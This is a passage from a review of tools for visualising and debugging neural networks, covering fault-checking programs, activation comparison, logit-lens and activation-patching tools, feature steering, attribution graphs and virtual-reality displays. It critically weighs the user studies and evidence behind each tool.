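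The histogram and the diagram together confirm that the ReLU was there and cut off the negative values. They do not establish whether it caused the poor results, and the evidence from the user study is less clear than that from the scenario. The study had four participants with master's-level training in information science, two of whom had already helped to define the tool's requirements. In an optional task, they received the networks from before and after the correction and had to explain what had been wrong and why the change helped. They found the changed layer by comparing the architectures, but they did not see a major improvement. Spinner and colleagues suggest that both networks produced blurry images because the compressed list had only ten numbers. The task was also easier than real debugging, since the participants could look for a difference between two diagrams instead of a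 fault in one.

In the other two tasks, all four participants reached the intended conclusions, in 22 to 40 minutes. The fastest was the least experienced and analysed the networks in less depth than the others. The participants called iNNspector intuitive or very usable, and their ratings of the time it would save them ranged from neutral to very high. Nobody did the same tasks with another tool, so the study can't show how much of their success was due to iNNspector.

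*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) is a simpler tool for people learning how training works. The user sets up a small network in the browser and presses "Play". Green pulses travel forward through the connections as the network computes its answer, red pulses travel back with the error, and the weights change as the red pulses arrive. In standard training, the program calculates all the gradients before it changes any weight, so this timing is only part of the animation. The user can pause at any point and read the equation for each unit.

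In their study, 31 graduate students freely explored seven tools for five to seven minutes each, then filled in questionnaires. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, NeuroViz averaged 80.97. TensorFlow Playground, an older browser demonstration from Google, averaged 77.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. NeuroViz scored significantly higher than four of the other five tools. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks. The question covered all seven tools, so this result can't be credited to NeuroViz alone.

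To measure whether people can find faults, researchers have to give them a network with a known fault and count how many find it. Usability scores and a feeling of transparency don't measure this, because a student may find the animation clear and still not notice that the learning rate is ten times too high. Some of the students asked that NeuroViz diagnose problems such as vanishing gradients for them.

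### Adding written checks to the curves

Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) ran an experiment of this kind with *UMLAUT*, a tool for developers who are not experts. It plots loss and accuracy and runs ten checks based on experts' rules of thumb. Each failed check produces a message with an explanation and a suggested fix.

Four of the checks are static, meaning that they examine the network before training. They look for missing activation functions, a missing softmax, a redundant activation function at the end of the network, and high dropout rates. A missing activation function matters because two layers without one between them can do no more than a single layer:

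W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The six dynamic checks run during training. They look for inputs outside the range from −1 to 1, values that are not numbers, image dimensions in the wrong order, a learning rate outside the range from 10⁻⁷ to 0.01, suspiciously high validation accuracy, and overfitting (memorising the training examples). The overfitting rule amounts to this:

```
after each epoch:
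    train_change = training loss − previous training loss
    val_change   = validation loss − previous validation loss
    if val_change > 0 and train_change <= 0:
        warn("possible overfitting")
```

The rule compares only two epochs and counts a rise of any size, so false alarms are inevitable. If the training loss is still falling while the validation loss has levelled off and varies randomly from epoch to epoch, four successive validation losses can come in 24 equally likely orders. Only one of these falls throughout, so the rule will give at least one warning in 23 cases out of 24. The rule can also miss real overfitting, because if some of the training images are also in the validation set, the validation loss will keep falling as the network memorises them.

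Other checks have arbitrary limits. For example, the dropout check flags a rate of exactly 0.5, although the typical range given in its message is 0.1 to 0.5.

Users can check these warnings against the curves. Clicking a message highlights the epochs in the plots where its check failed, and a timeline shows whether the warning appeared once or in every epoch. Some messages link to the suspect line of code, and some include a line of code to copy. In a usage scenario, Jordan, a park ranger, is training a network to recognise rare birds. Jordan follows one message to the layers that lack activation functions, pastes in the suggested code and retrains. An overfitting warning then leads Jordan to add dropout. When the warning comes back, Jordan clicks on it, sees that the validation loss rose slightly in just two epochs while the general trend was good, and dismisses it as a false alarm. That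 judgement is reasonable given the curve, but Jordan doesn't train for longer to test it.

### Fifteen developers and six planted faults

Schoop and colleagues recruited 15 people who knew the basics of machine learning but did not consider themselves experts, nearly all of them graduate students. Each participant debugged two short programs that train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, one with UMLAUT and one without. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of program and tool. Participants had 15 minutes per program, could search the web, and knew that each program had several faults and that a correct version would reach about 77% accuracy. A training run took less than a minute.

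Each program had three planted faults:

| Program | Planted fault | Effect on accuracy | UMLAUT check that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No softmax after the last layer | Stays at chance | Missing softmax |
| A | Dropout rate of 0.8 | About 6–20% lower | High dropout |
| A | Pixel values from 0 to 255 | Up to about 5% lower | Input range |
| B | Learning rate of −1,000 instead of 0.001 | Stays at chance | Learning rate range |
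| B | No ReLU functions | About 6–20% lower | Missing activation functions |
| B | Validation images taken from the training set | Up to about 5% lower | Validation accuracy |

With UMLAUT, participants found an average of 2.8 of the three faults and fixed 2.5. Without it, they found 1.8 and fixed 1.5. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004). A fault counted as found only if the participant named its cause aloud, and partial fixes did not count.

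This is much stronger evidence than a usability score, but it applies only to faults that UMLAUT can detect. All six planted faults match one of its ten checks, so the tool gave participants a list that included the right answers. One participant worried about faults outside those checks, and admitted to being less likely to examine parts of the program that UMLAUT had not flagged. Without the tool, the same person had felt more need to read the whole program. Repeating the experiment with an added fault that no check covers would show whether UMLAUT makes people miss such faults.

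The experiment also can't separate the effect of the plots from that of the messages. Participants without UMLAUT saw the loss and accuracy as printed numbers, while those with it got plots, messages and links to the code. Separating these effects would take at least two more groups, one with only the plots and one with only the messages.

The messages probably helped participants more than the plots did. All six faults are visible in the code, which is under 40 lines long, and each had a message describing it. The accuracy curve could not have distinguished the two worst faults, since both keep accuracy at chance. In their comments, participants mostly praised the explanations and the code to copy. The plots may have helped them dismiss false alarms, as in Jordan's case, but the study did not measure this.

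### Locating faults automatically

If the messages matter most, a developer may not need the pictures, and several tools are designed to locate training faults without them. DeepLocalize monitors the numbers inside a network during training, stops when it detects an error such as an invalid value, and reports the layer and stage of the calculation where the error occurred. DeepDiagnosis extends it to detect more symptoms and suggest fixes. Neuralint uses 23 rules to check only the structure of the developer's program, without training the network.

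Ghanbari and colleagues built deepmufl, which works on a network after training. It first separates the test examples that the network gets right from those it gets wrong. It then makes many altered copies of the network, called mutants, by halving some weights or replacing an activation function, for example. A change to a faulty layer should correct some wrong answers, while a change to a sound layer should mostly spoil right ones. In its most successful version, each layer's suspicion score is the average of this quantity over all of the layer's mutants:

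(share of wrong answers corrected) − α × (share of right answers spoiled)

The constant α balances the two shares. Suppose a network gets 40 of 100 examples wrong and α is 1. A mutant of the last layer that corrects 10 of the 40 and spoils 6 of the other 60 scores 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. A mutant of the first layer that corrects 2 and spoils 30 scores 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45. The last layer is therefore the better suspect. These mutations are interventions on a trained network, like in-place ablations, and they can't reveal a bad learning rate or unscaled inputs.

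The table gives results from two comparisons. Ghanbari and colleagues used 109 faulty programs from Stack Overflow. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) used 22 faults, 13 planted and nine from Stack Overflow. It measured recall, the share of the true faults that each tool identified.

| Program | What it examines | Faults located, of 109 | Recall, one accepted fix | Recall, alternative fixes accepted |
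|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepmufl | Trained network | 53 | – | – |
| DeepDiagnosis | Training run | 30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| DeepLocalize | Training run | 26 | – | – |
| UMLAUT's checks alone | Structure and training run | 25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Neuralint | Structure | 21 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| DeepFD | 20 training runs | – | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | Code | – | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Programs tend to do best on faults that their own developers chose. According to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), DeepLocalize detected 34 of the 40 faults in its original evaluation and identified the cause of 21, but it located only 26 of the 109 that Ghanbari and colleagues collected. UMLAUT's checks cover all six faults in its own experiment but located fewer than a quarter of the 109, and their recall on the nine real faults in the 2025 comparison was 0.07. The same caution applies to deepmufl's lead,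 because Ghanbari and colleagues selected faults of the kinds it supports. Including training, deepmufl also takes an average of 37 minutes, while Neuralint takes three seconds. The programs complement each other. Together they located 87 of the 109 faults, and only deepmufl found 21 of these, including the one in the network that could not output negative numbers.

GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, did best, using the code and a short description of the task but no training curves. It gave about 6.5 answers per program, which made it more likely to include the right one, but a larger share of its answers were correct than any other tool's. Its recall was perfect on the planted faults and 0.62 on the real ones. It may have seen some of the real faults in training, since they came from public posts. Kim and colleagues also left out faults in the training data, such as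 wrong labels, which nobody can find by reading the code alone.

Newer tools are meant to catch faults before a long training run begins. Theia, by Manke and colleagues, examines the code together with facts about the data, such as the number of classes and whether the images are in colour. It located 57 of 75 faults in 40 programs, while Neuralint located 17.

Gwardys built a library that runs 18 checks on a single batch of examples, typically in about a second. One check replaces the first example with a copy of the second and tests whether the network's answers for the other examples change. They shouldn't, but they did in GCViT, a published image network. A loss curve would not normally show this. Gwardys also planted 17 kinds of fault in 191 networks from families that were not used to develop the library, and ignored any alarm that the intact network also set off. The library detected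 78% of the faults, while a program that monitored training detected 48%. But of 28 real faults reproduced from Stack Overflow, the approach could have caught only three.

### Which faults need another run

A plot can confirm a fault when the fault appears directly in the data recorded during training. Examples are invalid input values, a layer whose weights should change but never do, and a network that never outputs negative values when many of the correct answers are negative. The developer can check each of these against the stored numbers or the code without retraining. Overlap between the training and validation data is also easy to confirm, but the developer has to compare the files, because high validation accuracy can have harmless causes.

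Claims that a learning rate was too high, a network too small or dropout too strong are about what would have happened with another setting, which can't be read from the plots of the original run. To test such a claim, the developer has to change only that setting and train again for the same number of epochs, preferably with several seeds. AutoTrainer, a program that repairs training problems automatically, applies a fix to the trained network and then continues training it. The repaired network therefore gets more training than the original, the same unfair advantage that the CIFAR-10 network reduced by Garcia and colleagues had.

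Even a successful rerun doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Kim and colleagues searched for alternative ways to repair each fault they studied, training every candidate ten times. For a digit classifier with a wrong learning rate, they found 240 other combinations of settings that worked at least as well as the known fix. On average, they found 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. If a developer makes the network larger and accuracy recovers, the original problem may still have been the learning rate.

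Plots are more useful here if the developer predicts before the rerun what they should show. If vanishing gradients were the problem, the fix should increase the gradients in the early layers as well as accuracy. If accuracy recovers but those gradients stay tiny, the fix worked for some other reason.

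## How can a user trace a single decision through a network?

A loss curve averages over many examples, so it can't explain why a well-trained network gets a particular input wrong. To trace a single decision, a user runs one input through the network, looks at the activations in each layer and compares them with those of other inputs. Tools for classifiers mostly stop at this comparison, but several tools for language models also let the user change an activation and see whether the answer changes.

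### Comparing one input with a group

*ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes the tool that Facebook deployed on its machine-learning platform. ActiVis first shows a computation graph, a diagram of the network's operations and the lists of numbers that pass between them. Facebook's graphs often had more than 100 nodes, so the user picks one node, such as the last layer before the output, to view its activations.

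The main view is a table with a column for each unit and a row for each input or group of inputs. Darker circles mean stronger activation. A group's row shows averages, so for a group G and unit j the circle represents

mean activation = (1/|G|) × (sum of aⱼ(x) over every x in G)

The user can define a group by its true class, by the network's prediction, or by the words or numbers in the data. The table appears next to a projection of the same activations and a panel that separates correctly classified examples from misclassified ones. Pointing at a group in the table highlights its members in the projection.

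In one scenario, a user called Susan has trained a network to sort questions into six categories by the kind of answer they call for. It often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description. Many of these questions begin with "What is", such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" Susan compares two numerical questions that the network got right with two that it got wrong, and the activations of the two pairs look very different. She then groups all the questions that begin with "What is" and finds no pattern in the group's row of activations. She concludes that the network may not have learned to tell such questions apart, and decides to train new versions, for example with longer runs of words as input.

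Her idea is plausible, but neither comparison tests it. The last hidden layer feeds the output directly, so questions that got different answers must have different activations there. The "What is" group also mixes several categories, so its activations would vary even in a perfect network. Rewording the questions would be a better test. If the network classifies "How wide is a golf ball?" correctly but misclassifies the original, and the same happens with most such pairs, the opening words probably cause the errors.

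Averages can also hide differences within a group. A unit that activates at 10 for half of the group and at 0 for the rest has the same average as one that activates at 5 for every member. Kahng and colleagues added the projection because some Facebook researchers warned during development that summaries of each unit could mislead.

Kahng and colleagues also observed three Facebook engineers and data scientists as each used the tool on their own text classifiers for an hour. One used the graph to learn how his network's convolutions worked, then found that some words he had expected to produce strong activations did not. Another noticed that texts with very different content had similar activations and that some units never activated, and decided to change some training settings. The case studies don't cover whether the new settings helped. They show that the tool gave experienced people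 ideas about their own networks, but don't establish whether those ideas were correct.

### Finding where two classes separate

ActiVis can compare several layers, but the user has to choose them. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents a tool for finding the layers of an image network that separate two classes. Each filter in such a network produces a grid of activations called a channel, and one layer can have over a thousand channels. The tool reduces each grid to a single number by adding up the absolute values of its larger activations, so that positive and negative values don't cancel.

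Each layer in the network diagram opens to show three views. The first is a projection of the images. Since a projection distorts distances, the second is a table that gives the overlap between every pair of images:

overlap = (channels among the strongest for both images) / (channels among the strongest for either image)

If two images share 60 of their 100 strongest channels, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. A high overlap between a white shark and a tiger shark means the layer responds to them similarly. The third view is a heatmap with a row for each channel and a column for each image. It puts the channels that differ most between classes at the top. A channel that responds only to tiger sharks appears there as a stripe across the tiger shark columns.

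The user starts near the output and works backwards. In a study that Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues describe in their 2026 revision, nine graduate students each chose an image that looked confusing in the projection, such as a white shark, and followed it back until the confusion became less pronounced. They all picked layers in the same late part of the network and suggested that retraining these layers might help, but nobody tested this. The layer where two classes overlap may not be the cause, because an earlier layer may already have lost the detail that distinguishes them.

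The tool's clearest success was helping a user find mislabeled images. In a projection of 50 images labeled "tiger cat", a few were far from the rest, and when the user opened them, they showed tigers. Anyone can confirm the error by looking at the photographs, without relying on the projection.

The evidence about single channels is weaker. Some channels at the bottom of the heatmap responded to the image's border regardless of what the image showed. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues removed channels from a late layer of a trained network and retested it on 50,000 images. Mean average precision was 0.500 with all the channels and 0.498 with 74% of them removed. This shows that most of the layer's channels were dispensable, but not that the heatmap is a good way to choose them. To test that, the researchers would need to remove the same number of random channels for comparison. On another network,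 two standard automatic methods scored about as well as the manual selection.

The same problem affects the last task in the study. Asked to find channels that misled the network, the students all chose from the bottom half of the heatmap. Removing their choices left the network's performance unchanged, but if those channels really had misled the network, removing them should have improved it. In a layer with so much redundancy, removing almost any small set of channels might have had no effect. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues did not expect a single correct answer and looked instead at whether the students reasoned consistently. Consistent reasoning shows that people read the display in the same way.

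### Reading a language model's state as words

Language models give the user something more readable than a grid of activations. A model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the state, which every layer updates in two steps. Attention copies information from the states of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward part, made of ordinary units, transforms each state separately. Information never flows from a later token to an earlier one.

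After the last layer, the model multiplies the state h by a stored list of numbers u for each token in its vocabulary:

score of a token = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. It then converts these scores into probabilities and picks the next token from them. The logit lens applies the same final steps to the states of earlier layers to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there.

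*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for non-experts based on this method. The tool shows a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the top-scoring token for the state at that row and layer. Clicking a cell lists the next candidates and highlights the earlier cells that could have influenced it. In one example, the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, "France" is the top-scoring token for the state at "Tower", and "Paris" is third.

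The model may not use a word that the lens reads from its state. Suppose a state has only three numbers, where the first is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome". The lens then reads the state (2, 1, 5) as "Paris". The third number affects neither score, but the next layer might respond to it by adding 4 to the second number, which gives (2, 5, 5) and the answer "Rome". In this case, the lens shows "Paris" and misses the third number, which determined the answer.

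Such readings are hard to evaluate, as Lincroft and colleagues saw in a workshop they gave for 13 philosophy students, using a programming notebook instead of PatchLens. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, and wrote a prompt that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, and ended with "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from this. The model may have represented a stereotype and then suppressed it, or "steward" may never have affected the answer. Several students asked for a way to test which explanation was true.

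The raw lens is also only an approximation, because it takes a step that the model normally applies to the last state and applies it to early ones. Researchers have trained lenses that correct for this. Lincroft and colleagues kept the raw version because a trained lens must be fitted to each model separately and adds a step that the model doesn't perform.

### Moving a state from one sentence to another

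Activation patching is the test the students wanted. It takes three runs and requires a source prompt and a target prompt that differ as little as possible but lead to different answers.

| Run | Prompt | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | None | Paris |
| Target | The Colosseum is in the city of | None | Rome |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in the city of | One state copied from the source run | Paris |

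In PatchLens, the user drags a cell from the source grid to the same layer of the target grid. In the example, the user drops the layer-20 state for "Tower" on "um", the last of the four tokens that make up "Colosseum". A third grid shows the patched run, in which the answer is now "Paris", and colours the cells that changed.

This patch establishes that, in this sentence, replacing one state at one layer is enough to change the answer from Rome to Paris. The lens alone could not have shown that. (An experiment with 61 non-experts did not settle whether PatchLens teaches people more than an older tool that only explains the architecture.)

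The patch doesn't establish what in the state made the difference, because it moves the whole state, thousands of numbers, and the word "Paris" is only one reading of them. The state might instead identify the Eiffel Tower, and later layers might derive the city from that. Lincroft and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the user learns that the tokens in the cell were information the output depended on. A user could investigate by patching the same state into "The Colosseum is made of". If the answer changes from stone to iron, the state carries more about the tower than its location. The user can reuse the source run for this test, because the state for "Tower" can't depend on the words that follow it.

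The patch also doesn't show that the information is only in that place. Patching the same token's state at a neighbouring layer might work equally well. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment at every layer and position. With 80 layers and a ten-token prompt, that takes 800 patched runs for one pair of prompts. PatchLens allows only one patch at a time, to keep the experiment simple.

A full search also needs a finer measure than whether the answer changed. Let d be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". A common measure of a patch's effect is

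effect = (d in the patched run − d in the target run) / (d in the source run − d in the target run)

If d is 6 in the source run, −4 in the target run and 3 in the patched run, the patch closes 7 of the 10 points between the source and target runs, so its effect is 0.7. A patch that raised d from −4 to −1 would have an effect of 0.3, but the model would still answer "Rome".

The coloured cells don't show whether the final token draws on the patched state directly or through the state for "city", because a cell can change without affecting the answer. To find out, a user would have to repeat the patch while holding the state for "city" at its value from the ordinary target run. If the answer is still "Paris", the information can reach the final token by another route. PatchLens doesn't offer this experiment.

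Results from one pair of prompts are weak evidence about other pairs. The same layer might not matter for less famous landmarks, or for a sentence that asks where a visitor to the Colosseum should fly. A researcher would choose many pairs in advance and report how often the patch worked across all of them.

Failures are also hard to interpret. If a patch leaves the answer unchanged, the information may be somewhere else, or the final token may already have copied it at an earlier layer. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a beginner can't distinguish such a result from one caused by a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool. Even a space at the end of a prompt can change the next token, and two people who tested an early version of the tool lost confidence in it after this happened.

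### Changing part of a state

Moving a whole state is a blunt test. A user who wants to change only the part of the state that concerns plants, for example, needs a way to divide it up. The sparse autoencoders in ConceptViz, the tool from the plant scenario, do this. Besides turning a state x into a list of features z, they turn the features back into an approximate copy of the state:

z = f(Wₑx + bₑ)
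x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Training makes the copy x̂ close to x. Each feature has its own column in W_d, which lists the numbers the feature contributes to the copy. ConceptViz strengthens a feature by adding a multiple of this column to the state while the model generates text, and suppresses it by subtracting a multiple.

The user first has to find a feature. ConceptViz compares the wording of the user's query with that of the feature labels, and ranks the model's 26 layers by how many of the closest 10, 100 and 1,000 matches each one contains. This makes thousands of features searchable, but a feature with a bad label may never come up. A layer can also rank highly because its labels happen to use the right words. The later views therefore matter more as evidence than the search does.

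Li and colleagues use "validation" for the last two steps of the plant scenario: testing new sentences and changing the feature. In their second scenario, the user searches for "superhero" and finds feature 6610, which is labeled as references to superhero characters and their stories and responds strongly to superheroes' names. Strengthening the feature makes the model continue "My favorite hero is" with names such as Dr. Strange, while lower settings produce more general descriptions.

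The user then looks for other features that respond to "Superman" and "Batman". Feature 12945 also responds to unrelated texts, so the user rejects it. Feature 9638 responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concludes that 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises and that 6610 represents heroes in general.

The Hercules test is a good one because a response from feature 9638 would have counted against its narrower description. But the conclusion about 6610 depends on whether that feature responds to Hercules, which Li and colleagues don't report. The steering test has the same weakness as the garden sentence, because the prompt already makes superheroes a likely topic. A stronger test would use a neutral sentence and compare the result with the effect of strengthening an unrelated feature by the same amount.

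Li and colleagues also ran a study with 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their own. They then rated the tool from 1 to 5, with average ratings ranging from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. The view for changing a feature averaged 4.58.

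The study does not report how many students found a suitable feature for negative emotions, or whether the features they chose in the free exploration held up on new texts. It therefore shows that the students liked the tool and thought it helped them check their ideas, but it does not show that their conclusions were right. One student said that it sometimes takes several attempts at changing a feature to find something meaningful. Repeated attempts are fine for exploration, but a user who tries ten sentences and keeps the one that gives the expected result has not tested the feature.

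### Connecting features across layers

A feature describes one state at one layer, so to follow a decision from the prompt to the answer, a user also needs to know how features in different layers affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each graph covers one prompt and one next token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible answers, and the lines between them show how much each node contributes to later ones.

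The graph describes a substitute for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues train a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward parts. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a very large number of features that are mostly zero, but it predicts the feed-forward parts' output instead of copying a state. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The largest version for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features.

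When this transcoder replaced the feed-forward parts of the small model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a varied set of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded tokens that the original model had predicted with high confidence. Still, a user who studied only the substitute would often be studying a model that gives a different answer from the original.

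Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute for each prompt. They hold attention at its values from the original run and add error nodes, which compensate for the transcoder's errors. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original's output. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

With these parts fixed, the contributions are simple to calculate. If a source feature has activation a and its connection to a later feature has weight w, its contribution is

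contribution = a × w

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "basketball" feature receives 3 from features for Michael Jordan, 1 from features for sport and 1 from error nodes. The user can trace four fifths of its input but not the rest, because error nodes have no inputs of their own.

A complete graph can have millions of connections, so the program removes the less important ones. For one prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes, and the resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features instead of errors or removed nodes. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87. In the interactive viewer, the user clicks on a node to see the texts that activate it and collects related nodes into groups. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the nodes by hand because no automatic method they tried was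 good enough, so the simple diagrams in their paper also depend on human judgement.

### Checking a graph against the original model

Because the graph describes a substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues use it to form hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. For example, the small model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph for this prompt has two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming any sport, and the other from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball. If the paths are separate, suppressing the start of one should lower the score for "basketball" with little effect on the start of the other, and this happened whichever path was suppressed.

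The experiments on addition were harder to interpret. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model, calculates 36 + 59, the graph has one set of paths for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph. The model may have added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The interventions support the division into two sets of paths, but don't explain what happens to the last digit when one of its inputs is missing.

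These checks are less strict than they might appear. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of a feature, which is a larger change than setting it to zero. In an experiment on acronyms, they also chose the range of layers that had the greatest effect on the answer, though fixing the range in advance would have made the test fairer.

Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed during the interventions, so the experiments can't reveal effects that depend on where the model directs its attention. In the acronym example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". The graph connects "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their initials but gives "National" almost no influence. They suspect that "National" mainly affects attention, which the graph leaves out.

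They also tested the method more broadly by comparing, for pairs of features, the influence that the graph predicted with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly. They also made the same change in the original model and the corrected substitute. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a short step in a graph is more reliable than a long chain.

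### How often the graphs explain an answer

In a companion paper, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure does not measure accuracy.

Users outside Anthropic can now make their own graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public viewer on the website Neuronpedia and a free program that works with several open models. Anthropic says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an answer. Users can also set features to any value with the program and see how the output changes, according to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page.

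Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, jointly reviewed this work, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, although the behaviours they studied were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. People had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the review. The researchers don't say how many of these graphs explained anything, but they report that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important paths.

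Even a graph with few errors describes only one run, such as a model computing 57 + 39. To learn how the model adds numbers in general, researchers have to compare many prompts, and the graphs may still give an incomplete account. Other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, whereas the graphs show many features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest in their review that transcoders can break up such geometric structures, because their training rewards preserving information but not its shape. A graph can therefore predict some interventions correctly and still miss the model's more general method.

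## Does virtual reality help people inspect a network?

A network with many layers is too large to show all at once on a flat screen, so the user has to scroll, zoom or open one layer at a time. Several research groups have instead put networks into virtual reality, where a headset shows each eye its own image and updates both as the wearer's head moves. People who try these systems tend to enjoy them. But no known study tests whether people are better at finding a known fault in a neural network with a headset than with a desktop screen, and the best evidence that immersion helps comes from experiments on much simpler graphs.

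### The case for immersion

In *An XR Environment for AI Education*, Gu, Garcia and colleagues give the usual reasons for using a headset. The wearer can spread a network out around them instead of fitting it on a monitor. Each eye sees a slightly different image, which gives an impression of depth. The wearer changes the view by turning their head or leaning forward, with no commands to learn. Users can also assemble and modify a network with their hands, which Gu and colleagues expect will help them learn.

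A headset's extra space lets the user turn and see something else, but it doesn't make more visible at once. Suppose a headset shows each eye 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, or 4 million, across a view 100 degrees wide. A 4K desktop monitor fits 8.3 million pixels into a smaller part of the user's view, so it shows finer detail.

Depth helps most where lines cross. On a flat screen, it can be hard to follow a line past a crossing. In a headset, users can separate the lines by moving their heads, because near objects shift more than distant ones. If the user moves 10 centimetres sideways, a line 1 metre away shifts by about 5.7 degrees and one 1.5 metres away by about 3.8, a difference of 1.9 degrees. If the lines are 10 and 10.5 metres away, the difference is only about 0.03 degrees, roughly half a pixel in this headset. Gu and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a larger display has more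 room for connections but places them further away, weakening the depth cues.

### Blocks, rooms and circles

*Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (VanHorn, Zinn and Cobanoglu, 2019) describes a system that lets medical professionals build an image classifier by hand. The user takes blocks from a shelf and lines them up. Each block represents a convolutional, max-pooling or dense layer, and throwing a block away deletes the layer. A ball beside the row shrinks as pooling layers reduce the image, and flattens into a line before the first dense layer. The user then presses a button to train the network, and a display shows its accuracy on a test set of tissue images.

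Removing a block and training again is a retraining ablation, like those in REMAP. The program allows at most ten layers and automatically moves dense layers to the end, so users can't build some of the faulty designs that a beginner might write in code. Its quick mode uses 7,000 images, 1,400 of them for testing. At 90% accuracy, a test set of that size gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. VanHorn and colleagues also warn that results often fluctuate between runs of the same network. Their slower mode trains each design five times and uses a separate test set of 21,000 images.

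*Using Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in Virtual Reality* (Meissler, Wohlan and colleagues, 2019) describes a teaching system from the German Aerospace Center. The learner enters a virtual room with a row of boxes on the floor, one for each layer. Each box has the proportions of its layer's output, so the learner can see how the data changes shape. Selecting a box shows the layer's input, operation and output on the wall behind it, with further details on the side walls. Gu and colleagues object that such designs rely on flat screens and leave the third dimension largely unused. In their own system, the learner sits at a real table, visible through the headset's cameras, with a small digit-recognising network curving around it.

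*An Immersive Node-Link Visualization of Artificial Neural Networks for Machine Learning Experts* (Bellgardt, Scheiderer and Kuhlen, RWTH Aachen University, 2020) describes a tool for experts based on node-link diagrams, which draw units as points and connections as lines. Textbooks use these diagrams for tiny networks, and Bellgardt and colleagues thought experts might benefit from seeing a whole working network this way. The tool arranges the units in circles, and the user flies among them.

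Oberhauser's *VR-ML* shows several models at once, including some that are not neural networks. Each model sits in a transparent box, and a retrained version appears above the one it came from. Layers added in the later version are marked in green, and layers removed are marked in red. In one scenario, the model is a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Ninety-nine trees classify a flower as one species of iris, and the user steps through the trees to find the one that disagrees.

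In another scenario, a neural network gives the same answer with a value of 0.39. If this is a probability, it is barely above the 0.33 expected from guessing among three species. The display still highlights the five most active paths in green, as it would for a more certain answer, so a user who looks only at the paths could miss how uncertain the answer is.

### How to draw 26,560 pictures

These systems show small networks. In *A walk in the black-box*, Linse, Alshazly and Martinetz (2022) wanted to display networks that people use in practice, such as ResNet50, a popular image classifier. Its convolutions produce 26,560 channels, or feature maps, for each photograph. The first convolution alone produces 64 maps of 112 × 112 activations, 802,816 in total, so drawing a ball for every activation would overwhelm a graphics card.

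The program DeepVisionVR displays each feature map as a picture on a flat, rectangular panel. Graphics cards draw surfaces as triangles, and each panel needs only two, however detailed its picture is. All the feature maps from the convolutions therefore take 53,120 triangles, which a modern card can draw easily.

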